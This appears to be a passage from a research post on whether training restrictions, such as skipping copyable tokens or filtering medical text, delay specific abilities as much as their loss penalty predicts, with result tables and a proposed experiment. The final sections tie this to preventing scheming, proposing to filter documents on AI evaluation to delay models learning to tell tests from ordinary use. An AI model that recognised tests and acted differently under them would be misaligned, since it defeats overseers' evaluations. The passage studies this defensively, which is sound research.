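The most direct evidence against a single loss threshold comes from a restriction on copying. Transformers learn induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, at about the same time as they start improving at learning from examples in the prompt, so some researchers had suggested that this wider ability builds on copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by removing the incentive to copy.

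The Hapax method doesn't train the model to predict any token that it could predict by copying. The model still reads these tokens, which make up 31.7% of the total. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters this way, along with an ordinary one. They also trained a third model, for only the first 5,000 steps, skipping the same number of tokens but choosing them at random.

| Model at step 5,000 | Loss on held-out text | Accuracy at copying random sequences |
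|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.67 | 93.7% |
| Random tokens skipped | 2.70 | 93.5% |
| Copyable tokens skipped | 3.76 | 13.3% |

The Hapax model's loss penalty is 1.09 nats, more than 50 times the 0.02 nats of the earlier examples. The researchers gave it 34 tasks that copying alone can't solve, such as answering "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing Greece paired with Athens and China with Beijing. It began to succeed at about the same point in training as the ordinary model, though it should have been far behind at everything if ability depended on average loss.

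By the end of training, the Hapax model scored 19.5% on these tasks and the ordinary model 20.6%. But the right answer sometimes appeared among the examples in the prompt, which helps a model that copies. When the researchers excluded those cases, the Hapax model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. So the same restriction severely weakened one ability but did not delay another, which if anything did slightly better.

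Almost all of the loss penalty was on copyable tokens. It averages about 3.4 nats per copyable token if these tokens are as common in the held-out text as in the training data. The Hapax model's loss was slightly lower than the ordinary model's on tokens that copying couldn't predict.

A popular smooth proxy for learning from context was also misleading. It measures how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, when the model has less context to use. The proxy jumped early in training for the ordinary model but got worse for the Hapax model, even though the Hapax model was learning the 34 tasks. Much of what the proxy measures is copying, and the two models had similar scores when Şahin and colleagues left out tokens that a model could copy.

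The main results come from one seed. Two more seeds run on different hardware showed similar patterns, as did a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters. Many of the tasks were hard for both models, so the result may not carry over to abilities that need much larger models or longer reasoning.

### Filtering out medical knowledge

Data filtering is the closest of these restrictions to a safety measure. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied whether developers can keep a model from learning dangerous subjects. Their models were too small to do anything dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They labeled the medical tokens in educational web pages and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters so that they did not learn from those tokens. The models could still read the tokens in one version of the filter and saw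 a placeholder instead in the other.

They measured the delay by matching loss on medical text instead of general text. With the placeholder, the largest model predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents instead of single tokens gave a factor of only about 30. Both factors grew with model size, as one would expect if filtering lowers the scaling exponent for medicine. The figure of 7,000 is uncertain because the models spanned only about two orders of magnitude in compute, so the comparison probably relies on extrapolating the unfiltered models' curve well below the smallest model.

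The effect on medical ability was consistent with a very long delay. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, the largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, while the unfiltered model did substantially better. The filtered models' scores on biology, other sciences and non-scientific subjects did not noticeably drop. A developer who looked only at loss on general text could easily have missed the effect on medicine.

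### Which experiments crossed an onset

The delay argument is about abilities that one model has and another still lacks. Comparing two models that can both do a task only tests whether they are at different points on the same smooth curve.

| Restriction | Loss penalty | Delay implied by loss | Change in ability | Crossed an onset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 | About 1.5% | About 1.6 | Within the noise | No, both models were far above chance |
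| Differential privacy | Not published | Unknown | About five years behind, worst on trivia | Unclear, from one finished model |
| Sparse weights | Very large | 100 to 1,000 | Not measured separately from loss | No |
| Less attention to grammar | 0.25 nats | Not calculated | Lower score, no sudden rise | Yes |
| No training on copyable tokens | 1.09 nats | Not calculated, but long | Copying crippled, other in-context tasks on time | Yes |
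| Medical filter | Large on medical text | About 7,000 on medical text | At chance on two medical exams | Yes, at one model size |

The experiments that followed training through the onset of an ability all restricted something specific. They show that a restriction can block one ability and spare another, but not whether a restriction that slightly slows all learning delays an ability by as much as its loss penalty suggests. A good test would be to train models in NVFP4, a four-bit format, and in 16-bit precision, and compare them on a task that neither can do at first.

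None of these experiments tried to prevent scheming. The medical filter resembles a filter for documents about AI testing, but its results may not carry over. Medical documents are fairly easy to label because medicine has its own vocabulary. A model could also work out how companies test AI from general knowledge of software and experiments, even without those documents.

### A direct test

A direct test would compare the delay factor predicted from loss with the one measured from ability. Medical exam performance would be a convenient ability to start with. Rathi and Radford found that their unfiltered models were too weak for these exams until they reached 1.8 billion parameters. Training a model of that size took about 4·10^20 FLOPs, assuming the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

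Researchers could train restricted and unrestricted models at five levels of compute, from 3·10^19 to 3·10^21 FLOPs, with ten seeds of each kind at each level. That range is wide enough to measure a delay factor of up to about 7. The 100 runs would take about 9·10^22 FLOPs, a little over a quarter of the compute Google used for VaultGemma. Each run should complete its training schedule, because the penalty measured at a mid-training checkpoint can be wrong. For example, NVFP4's loss gap grew by half in the final phase of training.

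The researchers would measure every model's loss on the same held-out text, per byte if the tokenizers differ, and separately on medical text. For the exams, they would record the share of right answers and the probabilities the model gives to the right and wrong options. They should also decide in advance what score counts as having the ability. Chen and colleagues instead placed the onset where the score's slope increases most. That works when the curve has a clear bend, but the formula always yields some point, even on a noisy curve with no real onset.

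Researchers should predict the delay before they test the restricted models on the exams. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unrestricted models reach the chosen score at 4·10^20 FLOPs and a loss of 2.60, and the restricted models reach the same loss at 7.2·10^20 FLOPs. The predicted delay factor is the ratio of the two compute figures, 1.8. This doesn't require estimating E or γ, because researchers can read the compute at a loss of 2.60 directly from each loss curve. If it takes until 1.4·10^21 FLOPs for half of the restricted runs to have the ability, the measured factor is 3.5, and the threshold must have moved to a lower loss.

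Ten seeds of each kind would be enough to distinguish a factor of 3.5 from one of 1.8 if the onset doesn't vary too widely. Suppose the natural logarithm of the onset has a standard deviation of 0.5 between seeds, so that runs typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.6. With ten seeds of each kind, the 95% confidence interval around a measured factor of 3.5 would run from about 2.3 to 5.4, which excludes 1.8. With three of each, it would run from about 1.6 to 7.8, which includes 1.8. Three seeds are enough to measure the loss penalty, which varies far less.

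The design also needs controls like the random skipping in the copying experiment. One group of models could have a restriction that produces the same loss penalty but is unrelated to medicine, such as coarser rounding. The experiment could also test all the models on an unrelated subject, such as history. If average loss determines ability, both restrictions should delay success on both exams by the predicted factors. If the medical filter delays success only on the medical exam, then which text the loss rises on matters more than the size of the penalty.

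The researchers could test a restriction against scheming by removing documents about how companies evaluate AI and measuring when models learn to tell a test from ordinary use, with math problems as the unrelated task. This would probably require larger models, because small ones may do no better than chance on either task. The researchers also can't learn whether the restriction makes scheming less likely from a model too weak to scheme, so they would have to measure that benefit in larger models than they use to measure the delay in recognizing tests.
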